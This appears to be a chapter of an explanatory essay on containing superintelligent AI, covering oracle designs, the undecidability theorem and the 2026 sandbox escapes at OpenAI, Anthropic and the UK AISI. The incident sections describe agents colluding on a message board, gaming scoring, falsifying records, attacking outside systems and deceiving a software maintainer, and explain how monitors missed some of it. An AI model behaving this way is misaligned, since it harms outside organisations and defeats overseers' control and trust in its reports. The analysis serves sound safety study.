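If the town has 32 dams, it can ask this oracle which one to inspect first. The answer carries five bits of information, whereas a page of text carries thousands. The town would do better to ask which dam has the deepest crack than which dam will fail. Announcing the answer doesn't change the crack, but if the oracle predicted that a dam would fail, engineers would repair it and nobody would learn whether the oracle was right.

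Some answers are hard to judge even afterwards. If an oracle picks a research project for funding, for example, nobody knows how well the rejected projects would have done. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest also funding a project chosen at random and rewarding the oracle according to how much better its choice performs.

This oracle can't warn the town about a kind of defect that nobody thought to put on the list. A short list excludes harmful answers that the designers didn't foresee, but it also excludes unforeseen helpful ones, which are a large part of the reason for building a superintelligence.

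The design also depends on knowing how long a message can be before it becomes dangerous, and nobody knows that. Suppose designers trust messages of up to five bits but want to ask a question with 1,024 possible answers, which needs ten. They could ask two oracles for half the answer each. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn that this is safe only if people can check the first half before they ask for the second. Otherwise, the oracles might each supply half of a dangerous message. For the same reason, each reward must depend on only one answer, so that an oracle has no incentive to plan a series of answers that are harmless separately but harmful together.

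The counterfactual oracle is safe only if it wants the reward its designers offer. If training left it with another goal, such as being free, a reward of zero wouldn't stop it from writing a persuasive answer. This design is therefore mostly a form of motivation selection. The list limits the oracle whatever it wants, so it is closer to containment by design. A hostile oracle could still send the engineers to the soundest dam, but the town would be little worse off than if the engineers had picked one at random.

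Owners would be tempted to relax either design, because doing so would make the oracle more useful. Trading firms already let programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, which leaves no time for a person to read a recommendation first. A firm that waited for that would lose business to one that didn't.

### Training an oracle to have no goals

Some newer proposals try to prevent an oracle from developing goals at all. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) adopts the counterfactual idea by suggesting that people ask an AI for probabilities as if its answers had no influence on the world. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) go further by proposing to train the AI inside the box so that it is very unlikely to develop preferences. They point out that earlier researchers instead tried to contain a superintelligence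 that already existed.

The proposed predictor would learn from a fixed set of data and would not be rewarded for anything that happened after people used its answers. The data would also separate facts from claims. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of a company that says its product is safe. The predictor would treat this as evidence that the company said so, and would estimate separately whether the product was safe. The aim is for the predictor to learn what people want without adopting their goals.

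Bengio and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, this training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. To cause the kind of disaster they consider, a predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions, and very few possible predictors would do that. If a disaster required 20 particular errors, each with an independent one-in-ten chance, the chance of all 20 would be one in a hundred billion billion. As with the count of routes, the result depends on the errors not having a common cause.

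*Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) describes possible common causes. A model might learn to search for whichever prediction would score best, including self-fulfilling ones. Or it might learn only from historical data and then behave differently once it had information that its predictions could affect events. Bengio and colleagues try to rule out such behaviour through training, but one step of their method, turning ordinary text into separate facts and claims, is so far only a list of requirements. Their result also doesn't cover honest mistakes or people who use a truthful predictor to do harm. Alice could still build something dangerous if the predictor's data didn't reveal the danger.

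### The theorem that superintelligence cannot be contained

If people can't judge an oracle's proposals, they might want a program that can. In *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016) argue that no program could judge them perfectly, which is a narrower result than the title suggests. The *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published a version in 2021.

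The proof relies on the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program with a given input will eventually stop or run forever. This is easy for some programs, such as one that prints a single word and stops. But in 1936, Alonzo Church and Alan Turing independently showed that no single procedure gives the right answer for every program and input.

No halting checker can be perfect. If somebody had a perfect one, she could use it to write a contrary program. This program would take the text of any program as input and use the checker to determine whether that program would stop if given its own text. If the checker outputs yes, the contrary program runs forever, and if the checker outputs no, it stops. When given its own text, the contrary program therefore does the opposite of what the checker predicted, so the checker isn't perfect.

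Alfonseca and colleagues show that a perfect harm checker would also be a perfect halting checker:

1. Suppose a procedure can always tell whether a program will harm people.
2. Take any program *T* and any input, and run *T* in isolation, so that it can't harm anyone.
3. Build a larger program that first runs *T* on that input and then, if *T* ever stops, does something harmful.
4. The larger program harms people if *T* stops, and harms nobody if *T* runs forever.
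5. So the harm checker's verdict on the larger program reveals whether *T* stops.
6. No procedure can reveal this for every program, so the harm checker can't exist.

No procedure can decide, for every program and input, whether the program will do harm. This result applies to a superintelligence only if we assume that it could run any program and do at least one harmful thing. An ordinary laptop can also run any program, within the limits of its memory. Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can prove opening a phone app won't start a nuclear war, yet people use their phones every day with good reason to feel safe. They doubt that people could be as confident about a superintelligence, but they accept that computability theory can't settle the question.

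Alfonseca and colleagues also appeal to Rice's theorem, which generalises the halting result to any non-trivial property of a program's input and output. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, objects that containment depends on more than input and output. Two programs might print the same answers, but one might also write a secret in its memory while working and then erase it, so that anyone who could see the memory would learn the secret. Rice's theorem doesn't apply to such differences. The proof above doesn't use Rice's theorem, but it does assume that *T* leaks nothing while it runs. Fox still expects the containment problem to be undecidable, partly because of Yudkowsky's role-plays.

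### What designers can still verify

The theorem doesn't rule out verifying particular programs. Yampolskiy, who is generally pessimistic about boxing, notes in *On Controllability of AI* (2020) that the result holds "only for arbitrary programs".

An example from Alfonseca and colleagues' paper shows how far people can get without a general method. A busy beaver is the program that writes the most symbols before stopping, among all programs of a given size for a very simple kind of computer. No procedure can identify busy beavers of every size. In 2016 the paper reported that about 40 difficult cases were still unsettled for programs with five internal states. In 2024 an online collaboration settled the remaining cases, checked the proof by computer, and confirmed that the record holder, which runs for 47,176,870 steps, is the busy beaver.

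Designers can also choose to build only programs that they can verify. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, argue for building AI systems from a limited set of operations already proved safe, and for making sure that every system eventually stops. Alfonseca and colleagues had anticipated this kind of reply, saying that formal verification works only for very restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains, and that a superintelligence useful against epidemics or poverty couldn't be so restricted.

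Designers may be unable to verify the superintelligence itself, but they could verify a much simpler part of the box. For example, if the AI is asked which of 32 dams to inspect, its answer could go through a gate that passes on only a number from 1 to 32. The gate is a short program, and engineers can prove that it does this however complicated the AI behind it is. The proof would not cover radio waves from the gate's wiring, which could also carry information. It also would not show that engineers should inspect dam 17 if the AI answers 17, because whether an answer is harmful depends on the world as well as the program.

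A box can also block whatever it can't verify as harmless. Alfonseca and colleagues' definition of containment excludes this, because it requires the control program to block harmful actions and allow every harmless one. An AI under a dozen metres of concrete is contained very well in the ordinary sense, but not by this definition, since its harmless answers can't get out either. The theorem shows that a checker that blocks whenever it can't decide must block some harmless programs, but not how many or how valuable they would be.

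Another reply is that real computers have limited memory, while the theorem concerns programs that can use as much as they need. A computer with *n* bits of memory and no outside input can be in at most 2 to the power of *n* states. If it is still running after that many steps, it has repeated a state and will never stop, so the halting problem for that computer can be solved in principle. But even 300 bits, enough to store about 37 characters of plain text, allow more states than there are atoms in the observable universe. Nobody could check them one by one, though a clever proof might make that unnecessary.

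In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) accepts that people can in principle verify a single, fixed, finite system. He argues that this isn't enough for an AI that rewrites itself, because no general procedure can determine whether a safety property will survive the next rewrite. In his view, only a system that has stopped changing its behaviour can keep a permanent certificate of safety, and such a system no longer counts as general. Owners could stop an oracle from changing by restoring it to the same state before each question. It would learn nothing from earlier questions but could still be very useful.

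The theorem therefore adds little to the case against boxing. It rules out a perfect, fully automatic test for harm, which few designers were relying on. The harder problem is deciding which answers are safe to act on, and that problem would remain even if someone could solve the halting problem.

### Assuming that the AI has unlimited power

Designers disagree about what to do when a barrier will probably hold but nobody can prove it. In *Omnipotence test for AI safety*, Yudkowsky turns the test from his 2008 chapter, which imagines an AI with powers like magic, into a design rule. If the AI would do harm with unlimited knowledge and power, designers should treat this as a bug and change the design, even if they are sure the AI will never have either. He compares this to NASA discovering that a rocket's engines would explode if four planets lined up. Its engineers would fix the program even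 if the planets would not line up for a hundred years, because the failure shows they have made a more general mistake.

One argument for the rule is that a design that relies on a superintelligence's limits depends on a guess about what those limits are. Yudkowsky also argues that a machine searching for ways around its barriers is already a failure, even if it finds none. Its builders have used computing power to search for ways to hurt them, when they could have written a different program.

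Arbital's *AI safety mindset* explains why the usual standards of engineering may be too low here. A bridge only has to stand up, but a secret code has to defeat every attack an opponent can think of, and a long record of failed attacks doesn't prove that the next will fail. Flaws that look harmless can also matter. Companies used to send automatic emails from addresses at donotreply.com, a domain they didn't own. A man registered it and began to receive misdirected messages, some containing bank statements and information about military bases in Iraq. The companies could have avoided this, without foreseeing any particular harm, by not using an address they didn't control.

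None of the older oracle designs passes Yudkowsky's test. With unlimited power, a counterfactual oracle could make its own predictions come true or take control of the system that scores it. Armstrong and O'Rourke assume unlimited intelligence, which is a weaker assumption than unlimited power. The low-bandwidth oracle fails, as any box must, because its only safeguard is the list of answers it must choose from. The predictor that Bengio and colleagues describe comes closest to passing, since a system with no preferences would have no reason to use its power.

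### Barriers that only have to help

Engineers who defend imperfect barriers can reply that nobody yet knows how to build a superintelligence that would pass the test. If companies are going to build powerful AI anyway, refusing every barrier that might fail would leave people with less protection. *AI Safety* recommends defence in depth, using several overlapping safeguards so that one can stop what another misses. It treats a predictor without goals as one of these safeguards.

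A barrier can also help even if an AI could eventually get past it. It may delay the AI while people look for a better solution, force it to depend on more helpers and equipment, or produce a warning. Suppose each escape attempt has a 10 per cent chance of success and a 30 per cent chance of alerting the owners, who then switch the AI off for good. If the AI keeps trying, it has a 25 per cent chance of getting out before they notice. A barrier that cuts the chance of success to 1 per cent per attempt reduces that figure to about 3 per cent, even though an AI that was never noticed would eventually get through.

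This calculation is much less reassuring for a superintelligence, which might not try to escape until it had a plan almost certain to work. The owners would get no warning, and a long period without incidents would be little evidence of safety. The case for imperfect barriers is therefore strongest for AI systems that still make mistakes when they try to get out.

Adding more barriers doesn't always help either. Arbital gives the example of Enigma, the German cipher machine of the Second World War. Its designers added a reflector, which sent each letter back through the wheels for a second round of scrambling. This made the machine more complicated, but it also meant that no letter could be encrypted as itself, and codebreakers made great use of that. Layered defences work best when the layers are simple and fail for different reasons.

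Yudkowsky accepts barriers as a backup. He suggests that people who have designed an AI not to want outside contact might also put it in a radio-proof enclosure, far from any phone mast, in case the design fails. He and the engineers could agree on every detail of that enclosure and still disagree about whether to switch the AI on if the enclosure were the only reason to think it safe.

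## The 2026 escapes from test environments

AI companies already train and test their agents every day behind imperfect barriers called sandboxes, which are usually virtual computers in a data centre. Few sandboxes are completely closed, because agents often need to install software or look something up. The companies leave a narrow opening for this, much as the owners of an oracle leave one for its answers.

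In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, each reported that agents had attacked real organisations or people during cybersecurity tests. Only OpenAI's agents broke out of a closed sandbox. A configuration error had left Anthropic's tests open to the internet, and AISI had deliberately given its tests internet access.

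Only unforeseeable routes directly support the claim that boxes fail because nobody can think of everything. A route is unforeseeable if competent designers could not have listed it, given what anyone knew at the time. It is foreseeable but unguarded if they could have listed it and did not block it. A configuration error is a failure to put in place a barrier the designers had planned.

### The attack on Hugging Face

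OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must use a particular software weakness to retrieve a protected piece of data, called a flag. The company had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each in its own sandbox, and did not intend them to reach the internet or one another.

Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the tasks included 198 that none of the company's models had ever solved. On 8 July an agent stuck on one of these tasks left a request for help on a shared internal service that supplied software to the sandboxes. Other agents found the request, and the exchange grew into a message board.

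The main independent account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, sent two of its staff and a researcher from the safety group Redwood Research to OpenAI for six days. They found that about 1,200 agents had used the board by 13 July and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of those agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

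The agents apparently aimed to learn how OpenAI scored them. Within hours of setting up the board, they had a way to produce the flag for any task without solving it. But they had read the published description of ExploitGym and expected the scoring program to check how each agent had obtained its flag. They aimed to find out from records on Hugging Face how the check worked, so that they could fool it. METR concluded that this was a higher priority for them than stealing answers. OpenAI's version made no such check, so the agents did all this, in the company's words, "for no improvement on evaluation score". The evolved radio also exploited its scoring rule, but it did so without a plan.

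The agents divided up the work. One agent sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active. When an experiment was likely to ruin the task of whichever agent ran it, others recruited agents that had little of their budget left. METR thinks that a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have achieved some of the results, even with much more time. But some agents ignored requests to pause and got in one another's way.

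Many agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One called it "arguably unauthorized" and carried on. Another hesitated until a different agent posted "GO" on the board, then treated that as permission. When the attack began, 533 agents were already active on the board, and more than 90 per cent of them quickly joined. Some refused, including one that called the activity "clearly unethical".

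About 7 per cent of the agents in METR's sample also falsified records of some of their own actions. The cases METR found were small tests, and the agents' written reasoning was about fooling the scoring program, not people. METR could not rule out larger falsifications that it had missed.

OpenAI reported that between 11 and 13 July, agents ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face servers, downloaded four private code repositories and accessed some internal data. They also misused an account on another company's service and an application that a customer was running on the cloud platform Modal. Agents then turned to OpenAI's own research systems, and by 19 July they had full administrator control of one group of computers. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data or its products.

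METR's investigation had limits. OpenAI set the investigation's dates and could remove non-public information from the published report. The investigators could not question the model that drove most of the attack. They had so many records that they relied heavily on AI to read them. They also did not examine whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances.

### What OpenAI had already seen

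Earlier agents had also used the service in this way. On 12 May, during training, an agent left a note there asking for a missing file, and by 26 May agents had used the service to reach the internet. An internal team noticed some of this activity around then. On 27 June, an alert led staff to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the service as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that stopping it was unnecessary. A week later, the agents' activity overloaded the service and it went down.

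Security staff then found that agents had gained control of the service. They took it offline, blocked the weaknesses they knew about and rebuilt it, which also erased the message board. OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. The next day, agents had a new message board and were back on the internet.

Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. Three days later, an alert at OpenAI led its staff to investigate, and on 20 July they connected the attack to their own agents. By then, nine days had passed since the agents first got into Hugging Face's systems, and ten weeks since the note about the missing file. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded from the company's report that OpenAI had missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

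Some of the flaws the agents used were previously unknown, so no designer could have listed them in advance. But OpenAI's staff had already seen agents use the shared service to contact one another and reach the internet, and in July they had guarded it only against the methods they had found so far.

Disconnecting the service would have closed many routes at once, including those that depended on unknown flaws, because agents used it for their main message board and as their main way to reach the internet. OpenAI disconnected it from the sandboxes after discovering the attack. The drawback is that agents need some way to install software to do useful work.

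OpenAI already had monitoring programs that read models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but it did not run them on these tests. It later ran its current monitors on the records and found that they would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. It also built a test of how readily models attack infrastructure during ExploitGym. The rate of attacks could fall more than a hundredfold when the models ran with ChatGPT's instructions and software.

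Most of the attack had been driven by an internal research model that OpenAI had not planned to release. The company locked that model away and paused some training. The other model involved was GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI now requires monitoring whenever a model at least that capable uses tools in reinforcement learning (training by reward) or in an evaluation. After the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI is also training models to stop or ask for help when a task is impossible.

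### Anthropic's open connection

On 30 July Anthropic reported three cases in which its Claude models had broken into real systems during tests, and in September it added a fourth. An outside partner had built all the tests. The instructions told Claude that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had given it access.

In one case, the model Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company with the same name as its fictional target, downloaded the company's user data in bulk and deleted records. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software in a public library. Fifteen systems installed the software, and the model used what it obtained from one of them to get into a security company's database. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), the hacking techniques in the three cases disclosed in July were basic.

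The fourth case happened in January, but Anthropic found it only in August, while gathering records for METR. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. It believes that none of the four would have happened if the tests had been cut off from the internet as intended, so the way out was an ordinary configuration error.

The error does not explain why the models went on attacking once they were connected. In July Anthropic said that Claude had apparently mistaken the real internet for part of a simulation. Anthropic later decided that it had relied too much on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, despite considerable evidence that it was not. Researchers reran parts of its test with clearer signs that the internet was real, and the model still attacked unless the evidence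 was unambiguous.

An internal research model stopped its attack after recognising that the systems were real, but in most reruns it carried on. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) therefore blames both a failure of operational security and faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task.

Anthropic also tested whether its new monitors would have caught the attacks. Those that block actions in real time caught them reliably. But another set, which reviews models' reasoning afterwards, missed the Mythos 5 case because it accepted the model's statements that nothing was real. So this kind of monitor can fail even when nobody has disabled it or hidden anything from it.

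Anthropic paused some training and cybersecurity tests after the incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). It also set requirements for outside partners to meet before they run unreleased models without the usual safeguards.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes milder cases, some from tests and others from the company's own use of Claude. The model ran commands on a server without permission, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, reached data that required a fee or an access token, and got around limits on its tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House.

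Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal and the behaviour "significantly less severe" than in the four break-ins. It left out names and some details to avoid exposing weaknesses in other organisations' systems, so outsiders can't fully check that judgement. These cases look foreseeable, because anyone who gives an agent a web tool with limits can expect it to run into them, but here the limits did not hold.

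### The UK test on the live internet

AISI gave agents a cybersecurity challenge on simulated networks and ran it 122 times with seven models. It allowed internet access so that agents could download tools, and it disabled the developers' filters against misuse. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs, all between 25 and 28 July. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

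Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) gives the figure for Mythos 5 alone as nine of 43 runs, or about one in five. The model's rate of misbehavior may differ elsewhere, because in some of these runs an error in the instructions made the task look impossible by permitted means. The runs were also not independent, since later agents found and used accounts and materials that an earlier one had left for them.

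In the most serious run, an agent tried to get harmful code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When somebody challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused to approve the code. Agents that hire people for odd jobs usually need only a willing worker, but this one was trying to deceive someone whose job was to check contributions.

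AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on the morning of 28 July and stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. By then the activity had gone on for up to three days. AISI found no resulting harm but wrote that the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases and depended on people being careful.

AISI stresses that no agent escaped from its sandbox or tried to. The route to harm was foreseeable but unguarded, because the agents had an open connection and nobody had told them whom to leave alone. The institute had accepted that risk with earlier models and did not reconsider it soon enough as models improved. The faulty instructions were a configuration error, but they explain only part of the misbehaviour, which also occurred in some runs where agents had what they needed to solve the task properly.

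The institute no longer gives agents internet access by default. It is adding finer controls on what they can reach, monitors that can block actions during a test, and checks that each task has a permitted solution. It has also scanned about 40,000 older transcripts for similar behaviour it might have missed, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

### Ordinary security failures

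Many security specialists would recognise most of these failures, in which somebody left a connection open, ignored an alert or gave untrusted software more access than it needed. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) emphasises gaps in OpenAI's monitoring and governance. On this reading, the remedies are also ordinary and include separating systems from one another, watching them and stopping a test when something looks wrong. None of the failures depended on the theorem that no program can judge every other program's safety.

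The companies' own evidence supports this reading. Anthropic's tests would have been harmless if the connection had been closed, and OpenAI had working monitors that it did not use. The general behaviour was also on record. METR's list *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, begun for a report on February and March 2026, now contains 44 cases of agents clearly acting against their users' intentions.

The legal news service Out-Law reported that some commentators wondered whether the incidents were a stunt to advertise the new models. This is hard to reconcile with the order of events, since Hugging Face announced its break-in before OpenAI had connected the break-in to its own agents. The theory also fits poorly with AISI's involvement, because AISI has no models to sell.

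### Designers losing track of the search

The other reading is that capable people at these organisations had thought about the danger and were still surprised. OpenAI had tested its sandbox. AISI expected agents to use the internet, but not the extent or severity of what they did with it. Anthropic had never tested a model on an exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs of whether it was simulated or real. In her personal account, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, calls the attack a major warning shot and says it might be the last one.

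The OpenAI case supports this reading best. The designers had planned for agents working alone, but the agents pooled what they found, which greatly improves each agent's odds of getting out. If each agent has only one chance in 10,000 of finding a way out, there is about an 86 per cent chance that at least one of 20,000 independent agents will find one. If the agents share a message board, every agent that reads it can then use the discovery, not only the agent that made it.

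The repair in early July also supports this view. OpenAI's staff closed the openings they knew about, and agents found others almost immediately. If designers can't foresee every route, we should expect this when they block particular methods instead of removing the channel. But the sandbox had no monitor reading the agents' reasoning, and it had a connection that staff already knew agents had misused, so a well-run box might have stopped the same agents.

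If these were ordinary failures, escapes should become rare once companies apply the precautions they already know about. If designers are losing track, agents will also escape from well-isolated, well-monitored sandboxes in ways their owners didn't expect. None of the 2026 cases is a clear example of this. They do show that organisations with strong reasons to be careful sometimes leave out known precautions, and containment by design has to work in such organisations.

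### What weaker agents can show

None of these agents was a superintelligence. Proponents of the argument can say that a far more capable system should be able to do at least as much, so the cases set a lower bound on its abilities based on real events instead of a story. Critics can answer that the boxes were weak too. Escaping through a service for installing software does not show that an agent could get past a gate that passes only a number from 1 to 32.

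It is only partly reassuring that people discovered the known cases. Agents at OpenAI caused an outage and agents at AISI triggered an alarm, mistakes that a superintelligence trying to stay hidden would presumably avoid. Other cases may have gone unnoticed, as Anthropic's January case did for about seven months. Anthropic's later search of 481 million transcripts makes a large number of similar cases there unlikely, but the search relied on Claude to review the suspicious ones.

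The harm was limited partly because the agents were trying to finish a test or improve a score and had no apparent use for wider damage. The limited harm is therefore weak evidence about what an agent with a more dangerous goal would do. But even these narrow goals led the agents to attack outsiders, which fits the argument from instrumental convergence.

Getting onto the internet is also only the first step on a route to catastrophe. None of these agents had to keep a laboratory supplied, run a factory or hold a group of human helpers together, and the models stopped when their owners shut down the runs. The incidents are good evidence that agents can get from a sandbox to other people's computers, but they provide very little evidence about whether an AI could go on to cause a catastrophe.
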